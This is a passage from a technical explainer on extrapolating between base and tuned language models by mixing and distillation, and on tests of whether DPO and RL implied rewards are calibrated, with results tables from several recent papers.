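The derivation uses whole responses, so in principle the student could learn the sequence-level mixture, which token-by-token mixing only approximates. The exact gradient for each token includes the signals from all later tokens. In the two-step example, those later signals would tell the student that branch b leads to a better continuation. Yang and colleagues follow common practice and use only the current token's signal:

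log π_T(y_t) − log π(y_t) + (λ − 1) · log( π_T(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )

where every probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A student that fully optimizes this signal at every position ends at the token-level mixture. Dropping the later tokens makes no difference to the target at λ = 1, but at any other λ it brings back the error from sampling one token at a time.

### Students below, at and above λ = 1

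The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, with long reasoning turned off, as both the reference and the starting student. The teachers were the mathematics and programming copies from the ExPO test. Yang and colleagues had trained them with GRPO, the mathematics teacher for 500 steps and the programming teacher for 300, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then trained students for 50 steps at values of λ from 0.25 to 1.5. A mathematics student learned from about 51,000 of its own responses, a tenth of the number used to train its teacher.

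As λ increased towards 1, accuracy and response length rose steadily from near the starting model's values towards the teacher's. At λ = 1, the student closely matched the teacher on both. At λ = 1.25 it did better than the teacher, but at λ = 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy could fall.

Yang and colleagues also trained one student on both mathematics and programming problems, using the teacher from each problem's domain. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

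| Model | Mathematics, one teacher | Programming, one teacher | Mathematics, both teachers | Programming, both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Domain teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| SFT on teachers' responses | – | – | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ExPO | 45.8 | 61.0 | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

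At λ = 1.25, the single student trained on both domains beat the relevant teacher on all seven benchmarks, which no other method did. Some margins were tiny; on one competition the student led by 0.3 points, about three correct answers out of 960. Yang and colleagues also chose λ = 1.25 using these same benchmarks, which favours that setting.

*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with teachers that have the same mathematics scores, and reproduced only part of this result. In mathematics, the student at λ = 1.25 again beat the teacher, by 47.5 to 46.0. In programming, the student scored 61.7 with one teacher and 62.9 with both, below the teacher's 63.5. (These programming averages count every problem equally, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) The gain in mathematics therefore looks fairly reliable, but the finding that a single student can beat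 all its teachers may not be.

### Choosing the reference model

When λ differs from 1, the choice of reference matters. We can rewrite the target as

π_T · (π_T/π_ref)^(λ−1)

This is the teacher, shifted further in the direction from the reference to the teacher. In the experiments above, the teacher was trained from the student's starting model, so that model is the natural reference. When a large teacher trains a small student, the reference could be either the student's starting checkpoint or the teacher's checkpoint from before its reinforcement learning.

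With the teacher's earlier checkpoint, the extra factor contains only what reinforcement learning changed. With the student's checkpoint, it contains every difference between a large model and a small one, including knowledge the student may be unable to learn. Yang and colleagues used the student's checkpoint with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher because the teacher's earlier checkpoint was not available. Increasing λ from 1 to 1.25 still raised the mathematics score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1 to 25.4, and that of a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3. The teacher scored 59.7.

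To compare the two references, they used a 1.7-billion-parameter student and their own 4-billion-parameter teachers, whose earlier checkpoint they had. The teacher's earlier checkpoint gave better average results in both mathematics and programming, but using it takes more compute because training has to run a larger reference model on every response.

Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, compared the probabilities that a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student assigned to about 11 million tokens of the student's solutions. The absolute log ratio of the two probabilities averaged 1.23 for style tokens, such as linking phrases and formatting, and 0.35 for mathematical tokens. A reward based on this log ratio is therefore, on average, about 3.5 times as large in absolute value for a style token as for a mathematical one, although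 mathematical tokens are about eight times as common.

Their alternative uses the student's own pretrained checkpoint as the reference. The ratio of the current student's token probabilities to the checkpoint's sets the size of each update. The teacher is used only to check the update's direction, and the method skips tokens where the two conflict. In five pairings of teacher and student, this raised average mathematics scores by 7.8 to 10.4 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The method no longer targets a geometric mixture, so it has no equivalent of λ.

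They also tested extrapolation. It beat ordinary distillation by 4.2 and 1.8 points with two Qwen teachers, but with MiMo-7B-RL, a teacher from a different model family, it lowered the student's score from 50.7 to 44.4.

### Extreme log ratios

Yang and colleagues suggest that students fail at large λ because training pushes them toward the highest values of the log ratio, some of which are errors. This failure is analogous to the broken text produced by decoding from the mixture at large λ. To address this, Sun and colleagues extrapolate only at tokens where the student already agrees with the teacher.

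They leave the distillation part of the signal unchanged and replace the constant λ − 1 in the extra part with γ · q. The weight q depends on the current token. If x is the log of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's, then

q = exp( −(eˣ − x − 1) / 0.007 )

The weight q is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and falls quickly as the gap between them grows. It is 0.84 when the teacher's probability is 5% higher than the student's, 0.51 at 10%, and 0.08 at 20%. The other factor, γ, is the same for a whole batch. It rises when more of the total log ratio remains after the weighting, falls when the remaining log ratios are large, and cannot exceed 1. Near the end of training, the average effective λ was about 1.8, well above the usual 1.25, but the extrapolation was concentrated on tokens where the two models gave similar probabilities.

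| Setting | Teacher | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | Best fixed λ | REOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one teacher | 45.99 | 46.28 | 47.47 | 47.47 | 47.66 |
| Programming, one teacher | 63.49 | 62.55 | 61.72 | 63.60 | 63.45 |
| Mathematics, both teachers | 45.99 | 46.43 | 46.98 | 46.98 | 47.01 |
| Programming, both teachers | 63.49 | 61.99 | 62.90 | 62.90 | 63.32 |

REOPD's scores differ from those of the best fixed λ in each setting by +0.19, −0.15, +0.03 and +0.42 points, which is too little to count as an improvement. Another of the paper's tests sets γ to 0, so it repeats ordinary distillation, and it scored 46.48 where the other run scored 46.28. Two runs of the same method can therefore differ by as much as REOPD's gain in single-teacher mathematics. REOPD's benefit is that it came close to the best fixed λ's score in every setting without a sweep, even though the best fixed value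 with one teacher was 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for programming.

Most of the improvement comes from the token weight. Removing it lowered mathematics accuracy to 43.39, below ordinary distillation, while a constant γ of 0.25 did exactly as well as the adaptive one when the weight was kept. The weight measures agreement between the teacher and the student rather than correctness, as Sun and colleagues point out, so the method will still extrapolate where the two share a mistake.

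### Separating direction from distance

A fixed λ only indirectly controls how far the target moves. The same λ moves the target much further at positions where the teacher and the reference differ greatly than at positions where they differ slightly. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) prove in *D²-OPD* that this can be harmful even when the log ratio is accurate on average. Suppose the teacher gives a group of useless tokens a total probability of one in a million, and an error raises their log ratio by 13.8. The mean squared error, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is only 0.0002, but at λ = 2 the target gives these tokens half of its probability if the log ratios are otherwise equal.

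Their method limits the distance directly. At each position, it starts from the teacher's probabilities for its 16 most likely tokens and forms the target

π_T · exp(b · d)

where d is a score for each token and b is the strength of the extrapolation. Ordinary extrapolation uses the log ratio of teacher to reference as d, and λ − 1 as b at every position. D²-OPD sets b to 19 unless this would make the KL divergence of the target from the teacher exceed a limit ε. In that case it lowers b until the divergence equals ε. With ε = 1, the useless tokens in the example could receive at most about 12% of the probability, however large the error.

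The score d combines two log ratios, one comparing the teacher with its own earlier checkpoint and the other comparing the teacher with the starting student. The method centres both, then gives more weight to the one that varies less. For example, if their variances are 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Training then minimizes KL(target‖student). This order keeps the training signal strong for tokens that the target favours but the student rarely produces.

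Fang, Wang and Pei tested the method on three pairs of Qwen3 models. The students were pretrained models, and the scores are averages over three mathematics competitions.

| Teacher and student | Start | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | D²-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 19.6 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 77.8 |
| 4B to 1.7B | 4.8 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| 30B to 8B | 27.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 78.4 |

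For the third pair, extrapolation with a fixed λ of 1.25 did worse than ordinary distillation. The teacher's earlier checkpoint was not available for that pair, so the reference was the student's starting checkpoint. For the first pair, raising the fixed λ from 1.25 to 2 reduced the score from 32.1 to 23.3.

Each result comes from a single training run, but a gain of 15 points over fixed extrapolation is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear that the distance limit caused it. The paper's ablations for the first pair removed one part of the method at a time:

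| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.2 |
| Only the student's starting checkpoint as reference | 45.1 |
| Only the teacher's earlier checkpoint as reference | 44.3 |
| No limit ε | 43.3 |
| No limit ε and b up to 10,000 | 42.7 |
| No extrapolation | 34.2 |

With b up to 10,000, the target puts nearly all its probability on one token, but the student still scored about 10 points higher than with a fixed λ of 1.25. The restriction to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens may already exclude most of the dangerous ones. For the third pair, loosening the limit even raised the score, from 43.2 at ε = 1 to 48.5 at ε = 16. The ablations also don't show that the teacher's earlier checkpoint is the better reference, although the two scores are close enough that another run could reverse their order.

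### Was the teacher over-regularized?

Yang and colleagues trained their teachers with a KL coefficient of zero, so if a student at λ = 1.25 beats its teacher, the reason cannot be that the teacher's coefficient was too large. Without a penalty, λ corresponds in the idealized case to the number of updates, so λ = 1.25 should resemble 625 steps of mathematics training instead of 500.

The mathematics results partly fit this explanation. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score from 46.0 to 46.9, and training for 1,200 steps in total raised it to 51.9, so the original teacher's training had clearly stopped too early. When Yang and colleagues extrapolated from the 1,200-step teacher, the student's lead shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3. But in programming, the lead over the single teacher grew from 0.9 to 1.2 points after longer training, so undertraining is not the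 whole explanation.

Longer responses may also contribute to the gain. Extrapolation made the students' responses longer, and models often do better on competition problems when they write more before answering. Yang and colleagues don't compare students and teachers at equal length. Length alone does not guarantee a gain, however. In Fang, Wang and Pei's experiments, students trained with a fixed λ of 1.25 generally wrote much longer responses than those trained with D²-OPD but scored lower.

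If the student never catches up with the teacher, extrapolation may only speed up training. For a student that starts as the reference model, the signal at the first step is exactly λ times the signal in ordinary distillation. An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as AdamW, largely cancels this constant factor. But as the student approaches the teacher, the ordinary signal shrinks, while the extrapolated one keeps pushing the student in the same direction. Fang, Wang and Pei's best students were still 12 to 32 points below their teachers after one pass through the data, so their gains don't show whether the teachers were too close to their own references.

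To show that a KL penalty had held a teacher back, one would have to train the teacher with a known β, retrain it at β/1.25, and compare the retrained teacher with the student at λ = 1.25, at similar response lengths. None of these papers makes that comparison, although Liu and colleagues made a similar one with decoded mixtures for Reddit summaries.

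## Testing the implied reward against the training objective

Decoding from a mixture and distilling it both rely on the log ratio of the two models. The mixture imitates a retrained model only if this log ratio differs between responses by the right amounts. Benchmark scores test this only indirectly, but we can test it directly with the two checkpoints and either the training reward or a set of labeled responses. The strictest tests check the size of the differences. Most published comparisons for language models check only whether the better response gets the higher implied reward, which is much weaker evidence about the mixture.

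### Comparing log ratios with a known reward

At the exact optimum, the log ratio of a response is r/β minus a constant for the prompt, so the log ratios of two responses to the same prompt should differ by their difference in reward divided by β. If β is 0.1 and the rewards differ by 0.5, the log ratios should differ by 5 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Tuning should then have multiplied the probability of the better response relative to the worse one by e⁵, or about 148.

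With the training reward available, the test takes four steps:

1. Sample a few dozen responses to each of many prompts from the base model.
2. Compute each response's training reward and its log-probability under both models, without temperature or truncation.
3. From each reward and each log ratio, subtract the average over the responses to that prompt, which removes the unknown constant.
4. Plot the log ratios against the rewards and fit a line. The slope should be 1/β, and the points should lie close to the line.

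The consequences of failing the test depend on how it fails. If the points lie on a line with a slope of 6 instead of 10, the effective KL coefficient is about 0.17 rather than 0.1. The mixture still works as intended, but λ = 2 lowers the coefficient to 0.083 instead of 0.05. If the slope varies between prompts, so does the effective coefficient. If the points follow a curve that flattens at high rewards, the mixture barely distinguishes good responses from the best ones, and a larger λ won't help much.

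Scatter around the line does the most harm at large λ. If the errors in the log ratio are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and unrelated to the reward, they add λ²σ²/2 to the mixture's KL divergence from the base model and nothing to its expected reward. With σ = 2, the added divergence is 0.5 nats at λ = 0.5, 2 nats at λ = 1 and 8 nats at λ = 2. Some of the scatter may have a recognizable cause, such as length.

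Repeating the test with responses from the mixture shows whether these errors affect which responses it produces. Any model built from the log ratio produces a response too often when the log ratio is too high. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mixture's responses lie λσ² above the base model's line on average, which is 8 nats for σ = 2 and λ = 2. The tuned model's responses lie above the line for the same reason. They also have higher rewards, so fitting a single line to both models' responses would make the slope look too steep.

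Even a perfect result would show only that training optimized the reward it was given, including any mistakes in that reward.

### Right and wrong answers

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, we can run a simpler test that needs no log-probabilities. The optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), so the log-odds rise by 1/β on every prompt. If the base model is right 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25, and with β = 1 the optimum has odds of 0.68, or 40% accuracy. The same shift should raise accuracy from 1% to 2.7% on one prompt and from 90% to 96% on another. Idealized training without a KL penalty also multiplies the odds by a constant factor, so we can still check whether the shift is the same on every prompt, although we can't predict its size.

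In the example, 32 samples from each model on a single prompt give the shift a standard error of almost 0.6, so a true shift of 1 is hard to distinguish from 0 or 2. The test therefore needs many prompts, and those on which both models always succeed or always fail add almost no information.

It can also miss errors that change the mixture's output. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, each with a probability of 10% under the base model. One tuned model raises both to 20%. Another raises the first to 35% and lowers the second to 5%. Both tuned models are right 40% of the time, so they have the same shift in log-odds. But at λ = 2, the mixture is right 64% of the time with the first model and 74% with the second. In the mixture with the second model, 98% of correct answers are the first solution. A model can therefore have the right shift on every prompt without having the right log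 ratios.

### A log-odds test on an image generator

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) applied the log-odds test to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The tuned version was trained with Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to image generators, with a small KL penalty. Its reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image shows the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

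Each model drew 32 images for each of 398 new prompts. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges accepted it. On average, tuning raised the log-odds of a correct image by 1.80, which multiplies the odds by about six. Bhatnagar then compared the results with what one common shift would predict:

| Measure | Prediction from a common shift | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the shift beyond sampling noise | 0% | 69% |
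| Change in the shift per unit of base log-odds | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Tuned model's accuracy | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Base images needed to match one tuned image | 4.5 | 7.2 |

(The last row assumes that someone can always pick out a correct image if there is one.)

The prompts did not share one shift, and tuning helped more where the base model was weaker. Bhatnagar's method of estimating the shift caused part of the error in predicted accuracy. But in simulations where every prompt had the same shift, that method underestimated accuracy by only 1.7 points, compared with 6.5 on the actual prompts.

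The variation follows the type of prompt. Some prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. People also judged one image from each model for every prompt, and their verdicts give these changes in the odds:

| Prompts | Base model correct | Tuned model correct | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a position (79) | 26.6% | 92.4% | 34 |
| Without a position (319) | 65.8% | 75.9% | 1.6 |

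If every prompt in a group behaved like the group's average, the first change would correspond to a KL coefficient of about 0.28 and the second to about 2. The comparison is rough, because averaging over easy and hard prompts makes the change in the odds look smaller. The base model in this table also used a stronger guidance setting, but Bhatnagar found that this made little difference. Because the contrast appears in people's verdicts, errors by the automatic judges cannot be its main cause.

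The implied reward could still be right, because Bhatnagar points out three differences between the training and the theory. The KL penalty applied to each denoising step rather than to finished images, the reward gave partial credit, and training stopped before the optimum. Partial credit alone could make the shifts differ between types of prompt. If an image with the objects in the wrong places loses more reward than one with the wrong number of objects, the optimum should change the odds more on position prompts than on counting prompts. Comparing the log ratios with the actual training reward would distinguish this explanation from a failure of training.

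Another possible cause is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Bhatnagar tried a formula that accounts for this, but it fitted the data much worse than a common shift and predicted an accuracy of only 49.9%.

In a mixture, the same λ can therefore have very different effects on different prompts. If we treat each group as a single prompt with the average accuracy, λ = 0.5 lowers accuracy from 92% to 68% on position prompts, but only from 76% to 71% on the others. A developer who measured only the overall average would miss this difference. The same test is easy to run on a language model trained on mathematics or code, since it requires only repeated answers from the checkpoints before and after training.

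### Comparing the gaps with people's preferences

DPO has no separate reward to plot against the log ratio, but it assumes that if one response has a reward Δ higher than another, people prefer it with probability σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. To test this, we can group new labeled pairs by the gap in implied reward and count how often people chose the response with the higher implied reward. When the gap is 2, they should choose it about 88% of the time.

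Suppose they choose it only 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If every implied gap is twice as large as it should be, the tuned model is the optimum at β/2 rather than β, and a mixture at λ = 0.5 would correct it. This error is plausible for DPO because the loss on a pair labeled once keeps falling as the gap grows.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, ran this calibration test on explicit reward models, the separate networks used in RLHF. They trained the models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The models were more accurate on pairs with larger reward gaps, but their accuracy did not closely match the probabilities implied by the gaps. Huang and colleagues suggest that the variety of the validation pairs was responsible, since these came from 241 pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries,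 compared with 47 in training. If explicit models are poorly calibrated on such data, we can't assume without checking that DPO's gaps are the right size.

### How often the implied reward ranks responses correctly

Most comparisons of implied and explicit rewards use accuracy, the share of labeled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the two scores are, so multiplying every log ratio by three leaves it unchanged, even though the tuned model is then the optimum at a third of the original coefficient. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that β/λ is the right coefficient, though low accuracy is evidence that the mixture will amplify the wrong differences, at least for responses like those in the test.

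Huang and colleagues compared explicit reward models with DPO models on the Reddit summaries, at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained both kinds on the same data in the same order, with the same learning rate. The explicit models reached accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%. DPO's implied reward was less accurate at all three sizes, across four random seeds.

The implied rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both generally fell during DPO training. The tuned model had therefore become less likely than the base model to write many of the preferred summaries, and a mixture with λ above 1 would tend to make them even less likely.

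*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implied reward with an explicit one, using two Gemma models and a Mistral model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two rewards did about equally well, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implied reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

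Lin and colleagues then changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the same kind of prompt but used responses written by different models, with GPT-4 supplying the labels. The implied reward did worse in both tests. The second test is particularly relevant to extrapolation because increasing λ moves the mixture towards responses unlike those the base model usually writes.

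In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether rewards respond to what a user asks for. For each task, several language models wrote four responses in different styles, such as a short, formal one and a long, casual one. The prompt was then reworded in four ways, so that a different response suited each version best. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

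This design gives a useful baseline. A reward that ignores the prompt always ranks the four responses in the same order. Whenever it is right about a pair under one prompt, it is wrong about the same pair under another, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. It also picks the best of the four exactly 25% of the time. The table compares this baseline with three of the rewards that Zhou and Li tested:

| Reward | Correct pairs | Best of four |
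|---|---|---|
| Any reward that ignores the prompt | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO model | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B, explicit reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The explicit Tülu 3 model shares the DPO model's origin, so it is a fairer comparison than the Skywork model, which had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 models. It still scores about seven points higher than the DPO model. The DPO model's score is close to the baseline, which suggests that its implied reward mostly favours the same styles whatever the user requests. A larger λ could therefore make a model less responsive to requests about style, although Zhou and Li did not test mixtures.

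All of these tests use responses chosen in advance, but a model can rank responses well without being able to write good ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implied reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than an explicit reward model's 98.0%, but the language model never generated a valid route.

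They also prove that this combination is possible in general. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, tuning doesn't have to multiply the probability of a correct response by more than e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 148. If the base model finds a correct route once in a billion attempts, the tuned model can rank routes perfectly and still find one only once in about seven million. In a mixture, these rare correct responses compete with all other rare responses, including those whose log ratios are mistakenly high. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure those mistakes.

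### Why the implied reward depends on wording

Razin and colleagues trace much of the difference between implied and explicit rewards to how each generalizes to new wording. An explicit reward model computes a feature vector for the whole response and multiplies it by learned weights. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar feature vectors, so raising the score of one usually raises the scores of the others. The implied reward is a sum of changes in token probabilities, so training most directly affects the tokens in the training responses.

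The effect is clearest with responses of one token. Suppose the base model answers "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 10% and "Nope" 10%. We train it with DPO to prefer "Yes" to "No", keeping the feature vectors fixed. The loss depends only on the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No", so no other logit changes. If training raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1, the new probabilities are 76% for "Yes", 17% for "Sure", 2% for "No" and 6% for "Nope".

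"Sure" has become less likely, although it means the same as "Yes". It is still exactly three times as likely as "Nope", as it was before training, so the two tokens have equal implied rewards. Mixing at λ = 2 also leaves that ratio unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, in this setting, training never makes the implied reward distinguish between two tokens that were absent from the training data. An explicit reward model can be trained to distinguish them if the feature vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

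With longer responses, the implied reward can even rank a paraphrase of a rejected response above a paraphrase of an agreement. Partway through a paraphrased agreement, the model's feature vector may be similar to its feature vector partway through an agreement from the training data. Training has made the original wording's tokens more likely in that context, which makes the paraphrase's tokens less likely. In contexts similar to a rejected response, training has made the original wording's tokens less likely, which can make a paraphrase more likely.

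Razin and colleagues found this reversal after training four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement with a statement over four of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time.

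An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing and means that increasing λ makes paraphrased disagreement more likely relative to paraphrased agreement. The mixture may still agree more often overall, because the original expressions of agreement can take most of the probability. But its answers would become more uniform, and those with other wording would be unreliable.

The difference was smaller in more realistic tests. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics. They then tested both kinds of reward on similar data, on data with the same kind of content but different wording, and on other subjects:

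| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

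The fifth row is the strongest evidence that the implied reward relies on wording, since its accuracy fell from 97% to little better than guessing even though the subject stayed the same. The third row is an exception to the general pattern, because the implied reward was ten points more accurate than the explicit one on mathematics and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Their results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap between the two rewards on data similar to the training set. The size of the gap therefore depends on the models, the data and the training settings, and we can't apply an average from one paper to another pair of models.

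Other explanations for the gap have less support. The experiment with Hamiltonian cycles is evidence against some researchers' suggestion that the implied reward is less accurate because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Huang and colleagues suspected, among other things, that DPO suffers because its loss applies to every token rather than only the last. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on the feature vectors of all the tokens, but this did not account for the gap, and neither did removing the reference model from the implied reward.

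These experiments all used models trained on fixed preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, so training can reward several wordings of the same answer if the model produces them. The log ratio of such a model may depend less on wording, but tests of DPO models can't establish that.

### Training on whole responses and mixing single tokens

Preference labels and most rewards apply to whole responses, but a mixture uses the log ratio one token at a time. We can define the value of an unfinished response as β · log E[ exp(r/β) ], with the average again taken over the base model's continuations. At the exact optimum, β times the next token's log ratio equals the value after that token minus the value before it.

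In the earlier two-step example with β = 1, the value is 1.24 at the start and 1.43 after token b. The better response that begins with b has a reward of 2, so the log ratios of its two tokens are 0.19 and 0.57. They add up to 0.76, the reward minus the value at the start.

The DPO loss does not ensure that the token-level ratios have this meaning, because it depends only on their sum for each response in a pair. Suppose a model first chooses between a new method and the usual one, then between a careful ending and a careless one. The only training pair prefers the new method with a careful ending to the usual method with a careless one. Here are two possible tuned models:

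| Response | Base | Tuned model A | Tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, careful (preferred) | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Usual method, careless (rejected) | 81% | 54% | 81% |
| New method, careless | 9% | 36% | 4% |
| Usual method, careful | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Both tuned models raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of six, so they have the same DPO loss at any β, and a test on the training pair can't distinguish them. But model A has learned to choose the new method, while model B has learned to finish it carefully. At λ = 2, the token-level mixture produces the new method with a careless ending 72% of the time with model A and 0.5% of the time with model B.

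The mixture uses token-level ratios, which we can test directly by stopping a response at several points, having the base model finish it many times from each point, and scoring the results. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the value at each point is β · log(1 − q + q · e^(1/β)), where q is the share of endings that are correct. If β is 1 and a sentence raises q from 20% to 50%, the log ratios of its tokens should add up to about 0.32. This test takes a lot of sampling.

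A less demanding experiment is to start a response with one model and finish it with the other. Bhatnagar did this with images, using 33 prompts on which tuning had helped a lot. When the tuned model took the first 8 of 40 denoising steps and the base model took the rest, 89% of the improvement remained. In the opposite order, only 30% remained. Most of the benefit in this generator therefore depended on the early steps, where errors in the log ratio would presumably also do the most harm. The same experiment with text would show whether the opening tokens of a response matter as much.

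### Improving a model with its own implied reward

An imperfect implied reward can still be useful for choosing between responses. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO. They first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on an existing set of preferences. In each later round, the model answered new prompts, a reward ranked the answers to form new preference pairs, and DPO trained the model on those pairs. They compared the DPO model's implied reward with a separate explicit reward model in this role, using the model's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark:

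| Reward used for ranking | Before tuning | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |

The implied reward added about one percentage point over two rounds without any new human labels, and nearly all of that gain came in the first round. The explicit reward added almost four percentage points.

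Bootstrapping of this kind can work with a less accurate implied reward than a mixture needs. It uses only the order of the responses, so it works equally well if every reward gap is three times too large. It also compares only responses that the model writes, whereas a mixture with a large λ searches for whatever has the highest log ratio. A reward that is good enough to choose between a few samples may therefore be a poor guide for extrapolation. Repeated bootstrapping can still strengthen the implied reward's errors. If the implied reward favors a certain phrase for no good reason, the model will label responses containing that phrase as better and then train on those labels.

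### Agents in unpredictable environments

When a language model writes an answer, the tokens it chooses completely determine the text. An agent that searches the web, runs programs or talks to a customer also receives replies that it doesn't control. These replies change what the log ratio measures, even if training reaches the exact optimum.

For each action a in a situation s, let Q(s, a) be the expected value after the action, averaged over everything the environment might do next. With a reward only at the end, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β). Taking logarithms gives

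β · log [ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is β times the logarithm of the normalizing sum. In reinforcement learning, this difference is called the advantage. It measures how much better an action is than the reference policy's usual choices in the same situation, with good actions counting for more in V(s) than they would in an ordinary average. The δ in the formula by Peters, Mülling and Altün for robot control plays the same role.

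If the environment is predictable, the value after one action is the value before the next. The intermediate values then cancel when we add up the advantages, which leaves the final reward minus a constant. If the environment is random, the intermediate values don't cancel, because an action can turn out better or worse than expected. The sum of the advantages leaves out this luck, so it no longer equals the final reward minus a constant.

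Suppose an agent chooses between two search tools. Tool A finds the right document 80% of the time and tool B 50% of the time. Success earns a reward of 1, β is 0.5, and the base model chooses each tool half the time. The optimal agent chooses A 65% of the time. Its log ratios, multiplied by β, are 0.13 for A and −0.17 for B. These differ by 0.3, just as the success rates do. But the implied reward of a run with tool A is 0.13 whether the search succeeds or fails, so a failed run with A scores higher than a successful run with B.

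Ordinary accuracy tests are therefore misleading for agents. Given a random pair of base-model runs, one successful and one failed, this implied reward ranks them correctly only 66% of the time, counting ties as half right. Yet the agent is exactly optimal, and no implied reward based only on its choice of tool could do better. Because the advantage ignores luck, it can show whether a particular action was sensible better than the final reward does. A run can fail even though every decision was good, or succeed despite a bad decision that happened to do no harm.

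The sequence-level mixture also stops being the right target. Reweighting whole runs by exp(r/β) would require tool A to succeed 97% of the time, but the agent can't make it succeed more than 80% of the time. Correcting the mixture with sequential Monte Carlo in a simulated environment would cause a similar problem when the weights depend on the environment's replies, because it would keep runs in which the environment happened to respond favourably. Mixing the two models' action probabilities avoids this. The result is exact for the last action if we treat each action as a single choice, but approximate for earlier actions because their value depends on how well the agent will act later.

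To test an agent's implied reward, we should compare the log ratios of different actions in the same situation with their average results. We can measure these averages by restoring the situation many times, taking each action and letting the optimal agent continue. In the example, the log ratios of the two tools should differ by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6 nats. If the agent has more decisions to make, the averages have to include the KL penalty on those decisions, because the optimal agent takes it into account.

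## What closeness to the base model guarantees

When the implied reward may be wrong, lowering λ makes the mixture rely less on it and moves the mixture back towards the base model. In theory, this limits how much more likely any response can be than it was under the base model, but it does not remove bad responses that the base model already gives.

### A limit on every response

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the tuned model is the exact optimum. The ratio of a response's probability under the sequence-level mixture to its probability under the base model is then

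exp(λ · r(x, y)/β) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) is the average of exp(λr/β) over the base model's responses. The numerator is at most exp(λ/β), and the denominator is at least 1 because no reward is below 0. So the mixture makes no response more than exp(λ/β) times as likely as under the base model. Bhatnagar derives this limit for λ = 1 and a pass/fail reward.

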